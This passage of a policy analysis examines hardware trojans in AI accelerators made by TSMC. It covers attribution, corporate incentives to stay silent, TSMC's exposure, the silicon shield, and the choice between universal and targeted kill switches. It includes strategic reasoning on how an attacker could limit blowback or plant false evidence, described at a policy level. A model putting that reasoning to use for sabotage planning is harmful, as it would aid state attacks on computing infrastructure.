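Other intelligence can reduce this dependence. Rid and Buchanan describe Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government and university networks discovered in 1998. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings. The combined evidence linked the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states can collect enough evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations. Nvidia and TSMC could probably work out together at which stage a trojan was inserted, but they would need a government's help to identify the sponsor.

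Investigators can link an attack to a state by identifying a person who took part. In 2014 the security company CrowdStrike connected a hacker's alias to a named man, then used his online photographs to place him at the headquarters of a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. Investigators of a chip trojan would have one advantage over CrowdStrike, because companies can list who had access to a file or a mask. Payments, travel or contacts might then tie one of those people to an intelligence service.

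Investigators who focus on individuals are also more likely to be swayed by prejudice. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists carried out the 2012 attack on Saudi Aramco, and assuming without enough evidence that Iran had directed them. An investigator who found a Chinese-born engineer on an access list could make the same mistake about China.

#### Suspicion of the designer

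Suspicion of Chinese espionage reached Nvidia in November 2026, although people tend to associate the risk of tampering with Taiwan. The US government was investigating a business associate of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, over possible help to China's spy agency and possible chip smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Beijing denied trying to spy on Huang. Nvidia then announced a new national security team, which will assess risks in its products, services and customers, according to Yildirim's *Nvidia Tries to Get Ahead of Jensen Huang's Week From Hell* (2026).

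The public accusations concern smuggling, export rules and the possible passing of information. As of early December 2026, there was no known public allegation that anyone had altered Nvidia's chips. If a laboratory had found a trojan in one that month, many people would have immediately linked it to the investigation, but the sensible first step would still have been to compare the silicon with the layout file.

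#### Blame after use

An attacker that uses its trojan usually leaves more evidence than one that only plants it. Investigators can see which machines failed and ask who gained from the timing, and they may be able to trace how an outside trigger arrived. Rid and Buchanan argue that governments put more money and political effort into attribution when the damage is greater. The chance of blame after use, au, should therefore normally be higher than ad.

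A state can become more likely to be blamed without the evidence against it getting stronger. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation. If accelerators failed across the United States in the first days of a war over Taiwan, the US government would probably blame China before anyone had opened a chip. It would probably be right, but a third state that wanted to widen the war could exploit this readiness to blame China.

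### Silence, convenient suspects and false evidence

Many of those who might find a trojan would have reasons to keep quiet. The designer would fear lost sales and demands for replacements, and the foundry might fear for its survival. A cloud company might prefer a private settlement to telling customers that it had run their work on compromised chips. Rid and Buchanan note that a company or agency may decide not to investigate the origin of an intrusion that has caused no obvious damage. An unused trojan would have caused none, although the cost of replacing the chips would make it harder to ignore.

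Governments may have other reasons to stay silent. An intelligence agency might want to study the trojan, watch for an attempt to use it or protect the source that revealed it. It might also fear that an announcement would provoke the attacker into using the trojan.

Rid and Buchanan nevertheless argue for publishing more than officials usually want, because details make an accusation more credible, let others improve on it and help other victims defend themselves. They contrast two American cases. In October 2012 the defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the Saudi Aramco attack and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later, without giving evidence of a link. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers and set out the victims, the stolen data and the timing. It held back most of the forensic evidence, but the details it published strengthened its case.

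A designer could support a claim about a trojan by publishing the trojan's location and the small piece of layout around it. Other laboratories could then check the stage at which the trojan was inserted, but not who sponsored it, because identifying the sponsor would probably depend on secret intelligence.

Companies that do speak up may blame each other, since the designer has an interest in showing that the trojan was added at the foundry, and the foundry in showing that it was already in the design file. Each also controls records that could clear the other. To establish who was responsible, an outside body would need copies of the design files, masks and access logs before either company could alter them.

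The attacker might also leave false evidence. Rid and Buchanan say that language clues and working hours are easy to fake in computer intrusions, though investigators still use both. A circuit contains few such clues, so a forger would probably have more success with payments, messages or login records that implicate the wrong person. Rid and Buchanan suggest that a separate team repeat the whole investigation when the stakes are high enough. If investigators discovered that evidence had been faked, this would also hurt the attacker, because it would rule out an innocent explanation for the circuit.

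#### The effect on the attacker's penalty

All these incentives lower ad. Let k be the chance that a finding reaches a government prepared to act on it, and p the chance that this government then blames the right state. The chance of blame is

ad = k × p

The table applies this to the illustrative trojan from the timing model, with a persistence of 0.9 and a penalty of 50 if the attacker is blamed after discovery. Without a penalty, that trojan was worth 17.4 to the attacker. The values of k and p are illustrative, and the other figures follow from them.

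| Situation | k | p | ad | Expected penalty on discovery | Value of the trojan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every discovery leads to the right state | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50 | 11.9 |
| The finder usually publishes, but the sponsor is uncertain | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% | 18 | 15.0 |
| The finder often stays silent | 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 10 | 16.1 |
| The finder often stays silent and the attacker plants false evidence | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% | 5 | 16.7 |

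For the same punishment, certain blame reduces the trojan's value by about a third, while a 20 per cent chance of blame reduces it by only about 7 per cent. Rules that require companies to report a trojan can therefore add to deterrence without harsher punishment, because they make blame more likely.

Rid and Buchanan single out Axelrod and Iliev's model, from which the last column comes, as an example of "faux-precision". The criticism is fair for the exact values, since nobody has measured k or p for a chip trojan. But whatever the exact values, a state that expects its victims to stay silent or blame someone else has less to fear from discovery.

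The chance of blame also differs between attackers. Rid and Buchanan argue that technically strong states are better at both hiding their own operations and uncovering those of others. Washington might be the hardest of the three to expose, because the leading chip designers and much of the expertise needed for an investigation are American. Its main worry would be that a Chinese laboratory could examine the same chips and would be eager to publish what it found. Beijing may expect to be blamed for almost anything suspicious in a chip, as in the ProASIC3 case. If it did plant a trojan, it would therefore be more likely to be accused, but the accusation might carry less weight because Beijing could point to earlier false ones.

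Taiwan's government would have the most trouble escaping suspicion if the trojan was inserted during fabrication in Taiwan, whether or not it was responsible. TSMC's customers could begin to doubt the company's chips without knowing which state had ordered the trojan.

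## What exposure would cost TSMC and Taiwan

If a laboratory found a trojan in a chip made by TSMC, the company would suffer whether or not it was to blame. The strength of that deterrent depends on how much business TSMC would lose, how quickly it would lose it, and whether the attacker cares about the loss.

### The neutral supplier

TSMC makes only chips that other companies design, and it promised when it opened in 1987 never to compete with its customers. Nvidia and AMD are rivals, yet both give TSMC their layouts before launch, trusting it to keep each company's files from the other and to make exactly what they sent. TSMC says it lets only authorised staff see a customer's engineering and production data. A foundry that serves competing customers and rival countries in this way is a neutral supplier.

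This neutrality has limits, because TSMC obeys American export rules. It stopped taking orders from Huawei in May 2020, when Washington tightened those rules. After TechInsights found TSMC's silicon in a Huawei accelerator in 2024, TSMC halted shipments to the client involved and notified Washington and Taipei, according to the Taipei Times (2025). TSMC argues that a foundry can know little about where its chips end up. Reuters reported in April 2025 that the US penalty could exceed $1 billion, which is under 1 per cent of TSMC's 2025 revenue.

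TSMC's revenue was NT$3.81 trillion (about US$122.5 billion) in 2025, and about NT$3.90 trillion in the first nine months of 2026 alone, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) reports that the company expects full-year growth of about 44 per cent, which would bring 2026 revenue to roughly US$176 billion (a derived figure). Processes of 7 nanometres and below, which TSMC classes as advanced, made up 79 per cent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter.

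In its annual report, TSMC claims 40 per cent of what it calls Foundry 2.0, a broad category that also includes packaging, mask-making and companies that manufacture their own designs, but it doesn't give its share of the world's advanced chips. Focus Taiwan reports that the research firm TrendForce, which counts contract manufacturing more narrowly, puts TSMC's share of the 2025 market at 69.9 per cent and that of Samsung, its closest rival, at 7.2 per cent. TSMC's share of leading AI chips is higher still. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) said that all of them still go through TSMC's factories, although Huawei's newer chips are an exception in China.

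A few customers provide most of TSMC's revenue. TSMC doesn't name them, but The Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom* identifies Nvidia as the largest. The table applies the 2025 shares to TSMC's expected 2026 revenue. The rows overlap, so they can't be added.

| Customers who leave | Share of revenue (2025, measured) | Yearly loss at 2026 revenue (derived) |
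|---|---|---|
| All those based in China | 9% | $16 billion |
| The largest | 19% | $33 billion |
| The two largest | 36% | $63 billion |
| All those based in North America | 75% | $132 billion |
| The ten largest | 78% | $137 billion |

### What suspicion cost other suppliers

No major foundry has ever been caught with a trojan, so any estimate of how many customers would leave has to draw on other suppliers that came under suspicion. The most useful cases are Supermicro, Cisco and Huawei, where customers or investors reacted before anyone had publicly proved that the products contained a deliberate implant.

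#### Supermicro

On 4 October 2018, Bloomberg published a story alleging that there were spy chips on Supermicro's circuit boards. Supermicro's shares fell by as much as 60 per cent during the day and closed down 41 per cent at $12.60 (Vanian, 2018, *Stock in Server Company Super Micro Cratered After Report Alleging Chinese Hacking*). Supermicro (2018) replied the same day that it had never found a malicious chip and that no customer had told it of one. In December, an investigation firm hired by Supermicro reported that it had found no such hardware.

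Nasdaq had delisted Super Micro's shares earlier that year because the company had failed to file its accounts, according to ABC News' *Super Micro Computer tumbles 25% on 10K reporting delay* (2024). Investors who already doubted the accounts may have been quicker to sell, and shares that trade off an exchange can fall further when many people sell at once.

Customers reacted much less than investors did. Supermicro's sales were about $3.4 billion in the financial year before Bloomberg's story and $3.5 billion in the year that included it. Sales might have grown faster without the story. Demand for AI servers later pushed the share price to a peak of $1,229 in March 2024, more than 50 times its level just before the story.

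Even so, the suspicion lasted. In September 2024 a photo caption in BNN Bloomberg's *Super Micro Plunges as Prosecutor Reviews Accounting Claims* (2024) still cited 14 former officials on China's alleged exploitation of the company's products. But the later falls in Super Micro's share price had other causes. The shares dropped about 25 per cent in one day in August 2024 over delayed accounts and alleged accounting manipulation. They fell 33 per cent on 20 March 2026, after US prosecutors charged a co-founder and two associates with conspiring to smuggle $2.5 billion of AI servers to China. StockStory's *Why Super Micro (SMCI) Stock Is Down Today* (2026) notes that the company was not a defendant. Even after that fall, the closing price, adjusted for a share split, was nearly ten times the price before the 2018 story.

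#### Cisco

Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance began in June 2013. That November the network equipment maker Cisco reported that its orders from China had fallen 18 per cent from a year earlier. Its executives said the disclosures had made Chinese customers hesitate. Orders fell before the most damaging evidence came out in May 2014, when photographs showed NSA staff opening a Cisco parcel to tamper with its contents.

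Snowden's leaks can't explain the whole fall in Cisco's orders from China. Orders also dropped 18 per cent in India and Mexico, 25 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in Russia, which suggests a wider slump in emerging markets. China also had its own reasons to prefer local suppliers, since a US congressional committee had urged American companies the year before to avoid Huawei and ZTE. China's central government purchasing list is stronger evidence of lost trust. Reuters found that it included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014, though Beijing's wish to support Chinese manufacturers probably influenced this as much as the fear of spying did.

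#### Huawei

Australia barred Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in 2018. In July 2020 Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of that year and told operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. Neither government published proof that Huawei had built in a backdoor for Beijing. British inspectors had found serious security defects in Huawei's software, but Britain's cyber security agency did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. Both governments worried about what Beijing could force the company to do in future.

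Huawei's revenue fell 29 per cent in 2021, but its sales to network operators fell only 7 per cent, according to its annual report. Huawei blamed part of the fall in network sales on China having finished much of its 5G construction. Most of the lost revenue came from phones and other consumer products, where revenue halved after American sanctions cut off the supply of advanced chips from TSMC and Huawei sold its Honor phone brand. Huawei's large home market limited the damage from the Western bans, but TSMC has no such protection because Taiwanese customers buy only a small share of its output.

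#### Applying the cases to TSMC

The share price is the quickest measure of lost trust, but probably the most exaggerated. The Business Times' *TSMC posts 6th straight quarter of record profit* (2026) puts TSMC's market value at around $2 trillion, so a fall as steep as Supermicro's would reduce it by about $820 billion (derived). That is nearly Taiwan's annual economic output, but foreign investors own more than 70 per cent of the shares and would bear most of the loss.

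The falls in sales were much smaller, ranging from no measurable drop at Supermicro to an 18 per cent drop in Cisco's Chinese orders. These figures probably understate the sales a confirmed trojan would lose, because Supermicro's customers had strong denials to rely on and nobody could show them an altered board. The known compromises of suppliers, such as the CIA's secret ownership of the cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and the explosive pagers of 2024, involved companies far easier to replace than TSMC.

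The damage would also depend on who was responsible. If TSMC found the trojan itself and showed that an intruder had altered a mask, many customers would probably accept new safeguards. They would be far less forgiving if managers or the Taiwanese government had known. TSMC kept its major customers after a serious but honest mistake. In January 2019 it discovered that a contaminated chemical had spoiled a large number of wafers, and it expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter.

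### Customers who can't leave

Customers who distrust TSMC can leave only if another chipmaker can take their orders. Samsung's contract chipmaking brought in $12.63 billion in 2025, just over half of what Nvidia alone paid TSMC. Even if Samsung dropped every other customer, it could not take over Nvidia's orders soon. Revenue is an imperfect measure of capacity because the two companies charge different prices, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

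Samsung has advanced processes and can win large orders. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from it over several years, to be made in Texas. In 2025 Intel began making chips, mainly its own processors, on its most advanced process, 18A. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel that August and would have a strong interest in sending it any customers that left TSMC. But neither company has a large spare factory. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, says its customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, according to The Business Times.

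Moving a design to another foundry also takes time, because each foundry has its own manufacturing rules and standard-cell library. Engineers can keep much of the chip's logic, but they have to redo the layout, replace licensed blocks that exist only for the old process, make new masks and test prototypes. Given normal design and manufacturing times, a large accelerator would probably take eighteen months to three years to reach mass production at the new foundry, provided the foundry has room.

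Chip designers have used two foundries before. Apple had both Samsung and TSMC make the A9 processor for its 2015 iPhones. In 2020 Nvidia had TSMC make its A100 accelerator while Samsung made its gaming chips of the same generation. But both companies planned this in advance. A designer that started looking for a second foundry only after a scandal would have to wait behind other customers.

In the first year, TSMC might lose almost no sales. The victims of a trojan would need clean replacement chips, and for most of them TSMC would be the only company able to make enough. According to Exame, TSMC's managers say that demand for AI chips still far exceeds what they can supply, so other buyers would quickly take any capacity that a distrustful customer gave up. When TSMC lost Huawei, which had provided about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2019, its total revenue still grew by about 31 per cent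 in dollar terms in 2020. But Huawei left because of sanctions, which gave other customers no new reason to distrust TSMC.

At first, customers could demand compensation, lower prices and the right to inspect masks and records. TSMC's gross margin, the part of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford large concessions. But accelerators sell for several times what TSMC charges to make them, so compensation for a whole product line could exceed all the money TSMC had earned from it.

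As a rough judgement, exposure might cost TSMC up to 10 per cent of its expected revenue in the first year and between 20 and 50 per cent by the fourth, as other foundries expanded and customers moved finished designs to them. At 2026 revenue, the later loss would be $35 billion to $88 billion a year (derived). The cases can't support a more precise estimate, but they cast doubt on Prvulovic's expectation that a company caught with a trojan would go out of business, at least while that company has no replacement.

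### Whose loss it would be

The prospect of this loss strongly restrains Taiwan's government and TSMC's managers. TSMC's 2025 revenue equalled roughly 14 per cent of Taiwan's GDP. That figure overstates the company's contribution to GDP, because some of the revenue pays for foreign machines and materials, but no other company matters nearly as much to the island. A Taiwanese leader who approved a trojan would risk that income and American goodwill.

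TSMC also has a commercial reason to catch intruders. In 2025 it noticed unusual access to files on its 2-nanometre process, and Taiwanese prosecutors then charged three people with stealing the company's secrets. The same monitoring could also help against someone altering a mask, though that is different from stealing files.

A foreign state that infiltrates TSMC doesn't face the same loss. If Beijing had recruited the insider, Taiwan would lose most of the revenue and the United States would lose most of the computing. Beijing might even welcome the damage, because customers would have less reason to depend on Taiwan, and their governments would have less reason to defend it.

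Beijing would also have something to lose. Chinese companies provide about 9 per cent of TSMC's revenue directly and buy many more of its chips through other designers. The Taipei Times gives the example of Xiaomi, whose phones use processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek. Customers who left TSMC would mostly go to Samsung or Intel, because China's foundries are well behind and sanctions restrict them. If Beijing hopes to control Taiwan one day, it would also be damaging an industry it expects to take over.

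The loss would be more serious for Washington. North American companies provide three-quarters of TSMC's revenue because they depend on it for their best products. Some American officials might like more production to move to the United States, but a sudden loss of trust would disrupt the American AI industry years before new plants could replace the supply.

An analyst weighing gains and losses should therefore count TSMC's lost business in full if the attacker is Taiwan, but only in part if it is the United States. If the attacker is China, that lost business could be a small loss or even a benefit. The benefit would be much smaller if investigators proved that China was responsible, since other countries would then blame Beijing more than Taiwan.

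A state that only wanted to damage TSMC wouldn't need a working trojan, because a detailed accusation can do damage even if nobody confirms it. Supermicro lost 41 per cent of its market value in a day after one such accusation.

### The silicon shield

Many people in Taiwan see TSMC as a form of military protection. The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. He argued that the world relied so heavily on Taiwan's electronics industry that the United States would have to defend the island, and that attacking it would damage China's economy too much for China to take the risk. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, used the phrase in Foreign Affairs in 2021, writing that the chip industry helped protect Taiwan and others from pressure by authoritarian states.

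In 2023 Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, told senators that a halt to TSMC's production could cost the world economy between $600 billion and more than $1 trillion a year for the first several years. An invader would struggle to keep the plants running. *TSMC's EUV machines are equipped with a remote self-destruct*, in Tom's Hardware, quotes Chen Ming-tong, then Taiwan's security chief, as saying that TSMC could not continue production without foreign components and equipment such as ASML's. ASML's machines can reportedly be disabled remotely, which would make capturing the plants even less useful.

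Critics doubt this is enough to prevent a war. Beijing wants Taiwan mainly for political reasons and might accept a severe recession to get it, as Russia accepted heavy economic losses when it invaded Ukraine. China might also see an advantage in stopping TSMC's production if the United States depended on it more than China did. In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a harsher version of the shield in the US Army War College's journal. Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, because they doubted the threat of American military action would remain convincing.

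Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the opposite argument in September 2025. He said that if Taiwan made nearly all of America's advanced chips, the United States would struggle to get the chips it needed to defend Taiwan. He wanted the United States to make half of the chips it needed. Taiwan's government rejected an equal split.

Even if the shield deters invasion, it does little to discourage tampering. An invasion would stop production, and everyone would know who had caused it. A hidden trojan leaves the factories running, so the attacker keeps its access to chips and avoids a united response as long as the trojan stays secret. The dependence on one foundry that creates the shield also makes a trojan more attractive, because that foundry provides a route into most of the world's accelerators.

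The shield gives Taiwan another reason not to tamper. Foreign governments tolerate their dependence on TSMC partly because they trust it, and exposure would lead them to pay for alternatives. Taiwan would then lose some of its protection as well as revenue. That loss of protection would help China if it was planning an invasion, which could make exposure more appealing to Beijing. But if the critics are right that chips don't deter China, Taiwan would have little protection to lose and China would gain little from weakening the shield.

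### How overseas plants change the loss

TSMC is already moving some advanced production abroad. Its first plant in Arizona began volume production at 4 nanometres in late 2024. By early 2026 TSMC had finished building a second, which it was preparing for 3-nanometre and newer processes, and had begun building a third. It also plans to make chips as advanced as 3 nanometres in Kumamoto, Japan, and is building a plant in Dresden that will make older types. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, and The Business Times reports that it has also considered investing in Texas.

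These plants will take years to change the balance. In 2025, before the latest expansion, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said Arizona would eventually have about 30 per cent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometres and below. AZ Big Media reported that he wanted the site to become an independent cluster of plants. The first American plant took more than three years from the start of construction to volume production, and TSMC was still planning its two advanced packaging plants there in early 2026. Until those open, TSMC has to send many Arizona wafers elsewhere for packaging.

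TSMC's foreign plants would limit its losses if a trojan were discovered in chips it made in Taiwan. A customer could move a design to Arizona far more easily than to Samsung, because both TSMC sites can use the same process and cell library. TSMC would then keep the sale even though Taiwan lost the production. A scandal limited to the Taiwanese plants could therefore speed up the shift of chip production to the United States that Washington already wants.

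That escape route would work only if customers believed the trojan was confined to Taiwan. If someone had altered the layout data before the masks were made, the Arizona plant could print the same trojan. But if both sites made the same product and an insider had tampered at only one, investigators could find the change by comparing their chips, since the untampered site would supply the clean reference that a single production line lacks.

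Overseas production also weakens the silicon shield, because the United States would have less to lose if Taiwan's plants stopped. Beijing would then gain less from damaging trust in Taiwan's chips, since some of the dependence would already be gone. A trojan inserted only in Taiwan would also reach a smaller share of new accelerators. But if an attacker could alter the design data shared by plants in Taiwan and overseas, spreading production across more countries would not reduce the number of altered chips.

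## Harm to the attacker's own computing, and the choice between all chips and a few

A state that disables a whole product line of accelerators also disables any chips from that line that it owns or rents. Even if some chips kept working, their owners could no longer trust them with secret or important work. The size of this blowback (Bu after use, Bd after discovery) depends heavily on which state attacks.

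### What each attacker would lose

The table assumes that the trojan is in the leading American-designed accelerators, such as Nvidia's.

| Exposure | China | United States | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data centres | Large but shrinking, as Chinese chips replace Nvidia's | Very large, with most of the world's AI computing | Small by world standards |
| Rented computing abroad | About a fifth of its AI computing | Small for its own needs, but its cloud companies rent out capacity worldwide | Some, mostly from American cloud companies |
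| Exports | Few accelerators, but many phones with processors from TSMC | Accelerators and cloud services | Chips and AI servers, which are among its main exports |
| Financial exposure | Shares in its technology companies and several hundred billion dollars of US government debt | Share prices, loans and pensions that depend on AI spending | A stock market dominated by TSMC |

The United States would lose the most computing, and its exporters and lenders would suffer too. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies forecast that new US export rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Nvidia expected no effect because other customers were waiting for the same chips. After a trojan scandal, those customers might not want them either. The cloud company CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against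 its GPUs, which would be poor collateral if nobody trusted them.

Taiwan would lose little computing of its own. Its losses would come mainly through trade, as TSMC and server assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta lost business.

### China's shrinking dependence

Beijing began to discourage purchases of Nvidia's chips well before Washington's latest restrictions. In August 2025 the authorities told companies to avoid the H20, a chip Nvidia had adapted for China, especially in government work. They suspected that it had hidden functions, such as tracking users, according to The Tech Portal's *China bars domestic companies from buying Nvidia AI chips citing security risks* (2025). By then, American lawmakers had proposed location checks on exported chips in the Chip Security Act. In September China's internet regulator told ByteDance and Alibaba to cancel their orders for another chip designed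 for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. Beijing then banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

Beijing showed the same reluctance towards the more powerful H200. The United States began to consider export licences for it case by case in January 2026, but Beijing withheld approval for large imports. By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times. It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips there in the previous quarter.

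Estimates of Chinese companies' share of China's AI chip market vary widely. The research firm IDC counted about 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share was 34 per cent and Huawei's 28 per cent, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). The five Chinese companies it names had 47 per cent between them, and smaller ones would raise the Chinese total somewhat. TrendForce, however, expects Chinese companies to take nearly 90 per cent of sales in 2026, and the investment bank Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8 per cent. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports both forecasts.

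IDC's figure is the better guide because it is based on past shipments. But it counts weak and strong chips equally, so it probably understates how much of China's computing power still comes from Nvidia.

#### The Ascend dies from TSMC

Chips sold under a Chinese brand may contain silicon made elsewhere. Huawei used shell companies to get around the US ban on its orders from TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis and the analyst Lennart Heim both estimate that it obtained about 3 million Ascend 910B dies this way in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Huawei's 910C accelerator uses two of these dies, so 3 million could make 1.4 to 1.5 million accelerators. Huawei shipped about 812,000 accelerators of all types in 2025, so the stock could have covered more than a year and a half of shipments at that rate (calculated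 from these figures).

A trojan in Nvidia's masks would not have reached these dies, which had their own masks. But tampering with a cell library that TSMC supplied to many customers might have altered them too. A Taiwanese or American agency that knew who the real buyer was could also have targeted these dies specifically. There is no public evidence that anyone did either.

This dependence is also declining. The Chinese foundry SMIC makes Huawei's current chip, the 950PR, although Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) says SMIC gets far fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does on a comparable process.

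#### Rented computing and the rule of 16 November

Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, mostly in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips provided about a fifth of China's AI computing in November 2026. It puts the rented share of computing suited to training the most advanced models at a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast in October that rented computing would reach 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

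On 16 November the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if they know the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

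How much rented computing China will lose depends on enforcement. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, an exemption that officials could interpret broadly, and ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States. If Chinese companies moved their work there, an attack on American data centres would hit them too.

#### Beijing's loss in months

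The replacement formula for a kill switch, 9 × log₂(1 + f) months for the loss of a fraction f, gives a rough idea of the harm to China's own computing. The table uses the formula to calculate the months for a trojan in every Nvidia chip, assuming that all the rented chips are Nvidia's. Bernstein estimated the first and last shares, and IDC measured the middle one.

| Nvidia's share of chips in China | Loss with no rented computing | Loss if a fifth of all computing is rented |
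|---|---|---|
| 66% (2024) | 6.6 months | 7.1 months |
| 34% (first half of 2026) | 3.8 months | 5.0 months |
| 8% (forecast for 2026) | 1.0 month | 3.0 months |

Decoupling therefore weakens this deterrent considerably, and rented chips account for most of what remains. The table treats shares of one year's shipments as shares of everything in service, so it shows the change happening sooner than it really does. It also assumes that China could buy replacements freely, which it can't. ChinaTalk's model implies much greater harm from losing the rented chips alone. In that model, each tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops would delay its most advanced computing by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so losing all of the rented computing would mean a delay of over ten months (derived).

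China's leading AI developers still depend on American chips from Nvidia to train their flagship models, and Huawei's planned output of about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026 falls far short of demand, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that US rules still allow, although one source told Reuters that buyers might get only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next model, V5, on Huawei's chips. If that works, it will be the best evidence so far that China can develop frontier models without Nvidia.

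Washington's export controls give Beijing more reason to plant a trojan in Nvidia's chips, because they reduce the number of Chinese machines it would hit and widen the American lead that a kill switch could remove. Jensen Huang and other critics of the controls argue that China should stay reliant on American technology. Supporters reply that selling China more chips would not keep it reliant for long, because Beijing has already decided to become independent. The H200s in Hong Kong are evidence for the supporters' view, but the millions of orders for weaker cards suggest that Chinese companies are less eager to decouple than their government is.

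Decoupling also removes a possible warning sign. If the United States suddenly told its agencies to stop using Nvidia's chips, people would ask why. But China has been telling its companies to avoid them for over a year, because it suspects they contain hidden functions and wants to depend less on foreign technology. An analyst could learn very little from another such order from China.

### Interdependence as a restraint and as a weapon

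The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), argues that entanglement can deter states, meaning ties that make a successful attack harm the attacker as well as the victim. This can work even if the victim has poor defences and never retaliates. One of his examples is a Chinese attack on the American power grid, which would hurt China because the two economies are closely connected. He adds that entanglement restrains a country like North Korea much less, because it has few such ties.

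Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman emphasise the opposite danger in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can use it to spy on others or to cut them off. Their main examples are the internet and SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States obtained financial data from SWIFT, and American and European pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. Everyone else could continue to use the system, so the states behind the pressure suffered little of the harm.

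For AI chips, the disagreement is about whether an attacker can hurt a rival without hurting itself. A trojan that disables every chip fits Nye's argument, because either the United States or Taiwan would suffer severely from its own attack. If the trojan affected only a rival's chips, the case would be closer to SWIFT, and entanglement would provide much less protection.

Farrell and Newman's theory also helps explain why Washington may not need a trojan. It has legal power over Nvidia and considerable influence over TSMC, so it can openly deny China computing power, as the November rule does. China lacks that power over advanced chips, though it has a similar hold over certain minerals. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* recounts that China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December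 2024 and suspended the ban after a trade truce in 2025. A trojan planted through TSMC would give Beijing hidden control over a hub that it has no legal power over.

Farrell and Newman expect states threatened in this way to look for alternatives to the network, as China is doing. Each use of a hub as a weapon therefore tends to weaken the entanglement that Nye's argument relies on. The argument still describes the United States and Taiwan well, but China less well each year.

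### All chips or a few

An attacker can reduce the harm to its own computing by altering only the chips that a target will use, or by altering every chip but triggering the trojan only at the target. The table compares these two options with a trojan that is present and triggered everywhere.

| Form of trojan | Blowback | Chance of discovery | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| In every chip, triggered everywhere | Highest | High, because any copy can reveal it | Most of a rival's computing |
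| In a custom chip made for one buyer | Low | Low in the wider market, higher if the buyer checks | One company's computing |
| In an export version | Low for the exporting state | Moderate, because the buyers are already suspicious | Whatever the target still imports |
| In chips sent by one delivery route | Low, unless the chips go astray | Low overall, higher if the buyer compares deliveries | A limited number of chips |
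| In every chip, triggered only at chosen targets | Lower after use, but high after discovery | As high as for the first form | Only the chosen targets, which the attacker can pick later |

Google, Amazon and several Chinese companies have accelerators made to their own designs. Each design has its own masks, so an attacker could target one buyer without making two versions of the same product. But the buyer may have the layout file and can compare it with the silicon, which an ordinary Nvidia customer can't do. There are also fewer chances to target Chinese designs at TSMC. The November rule tightened the checks on foundries, and ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance and Baidu.

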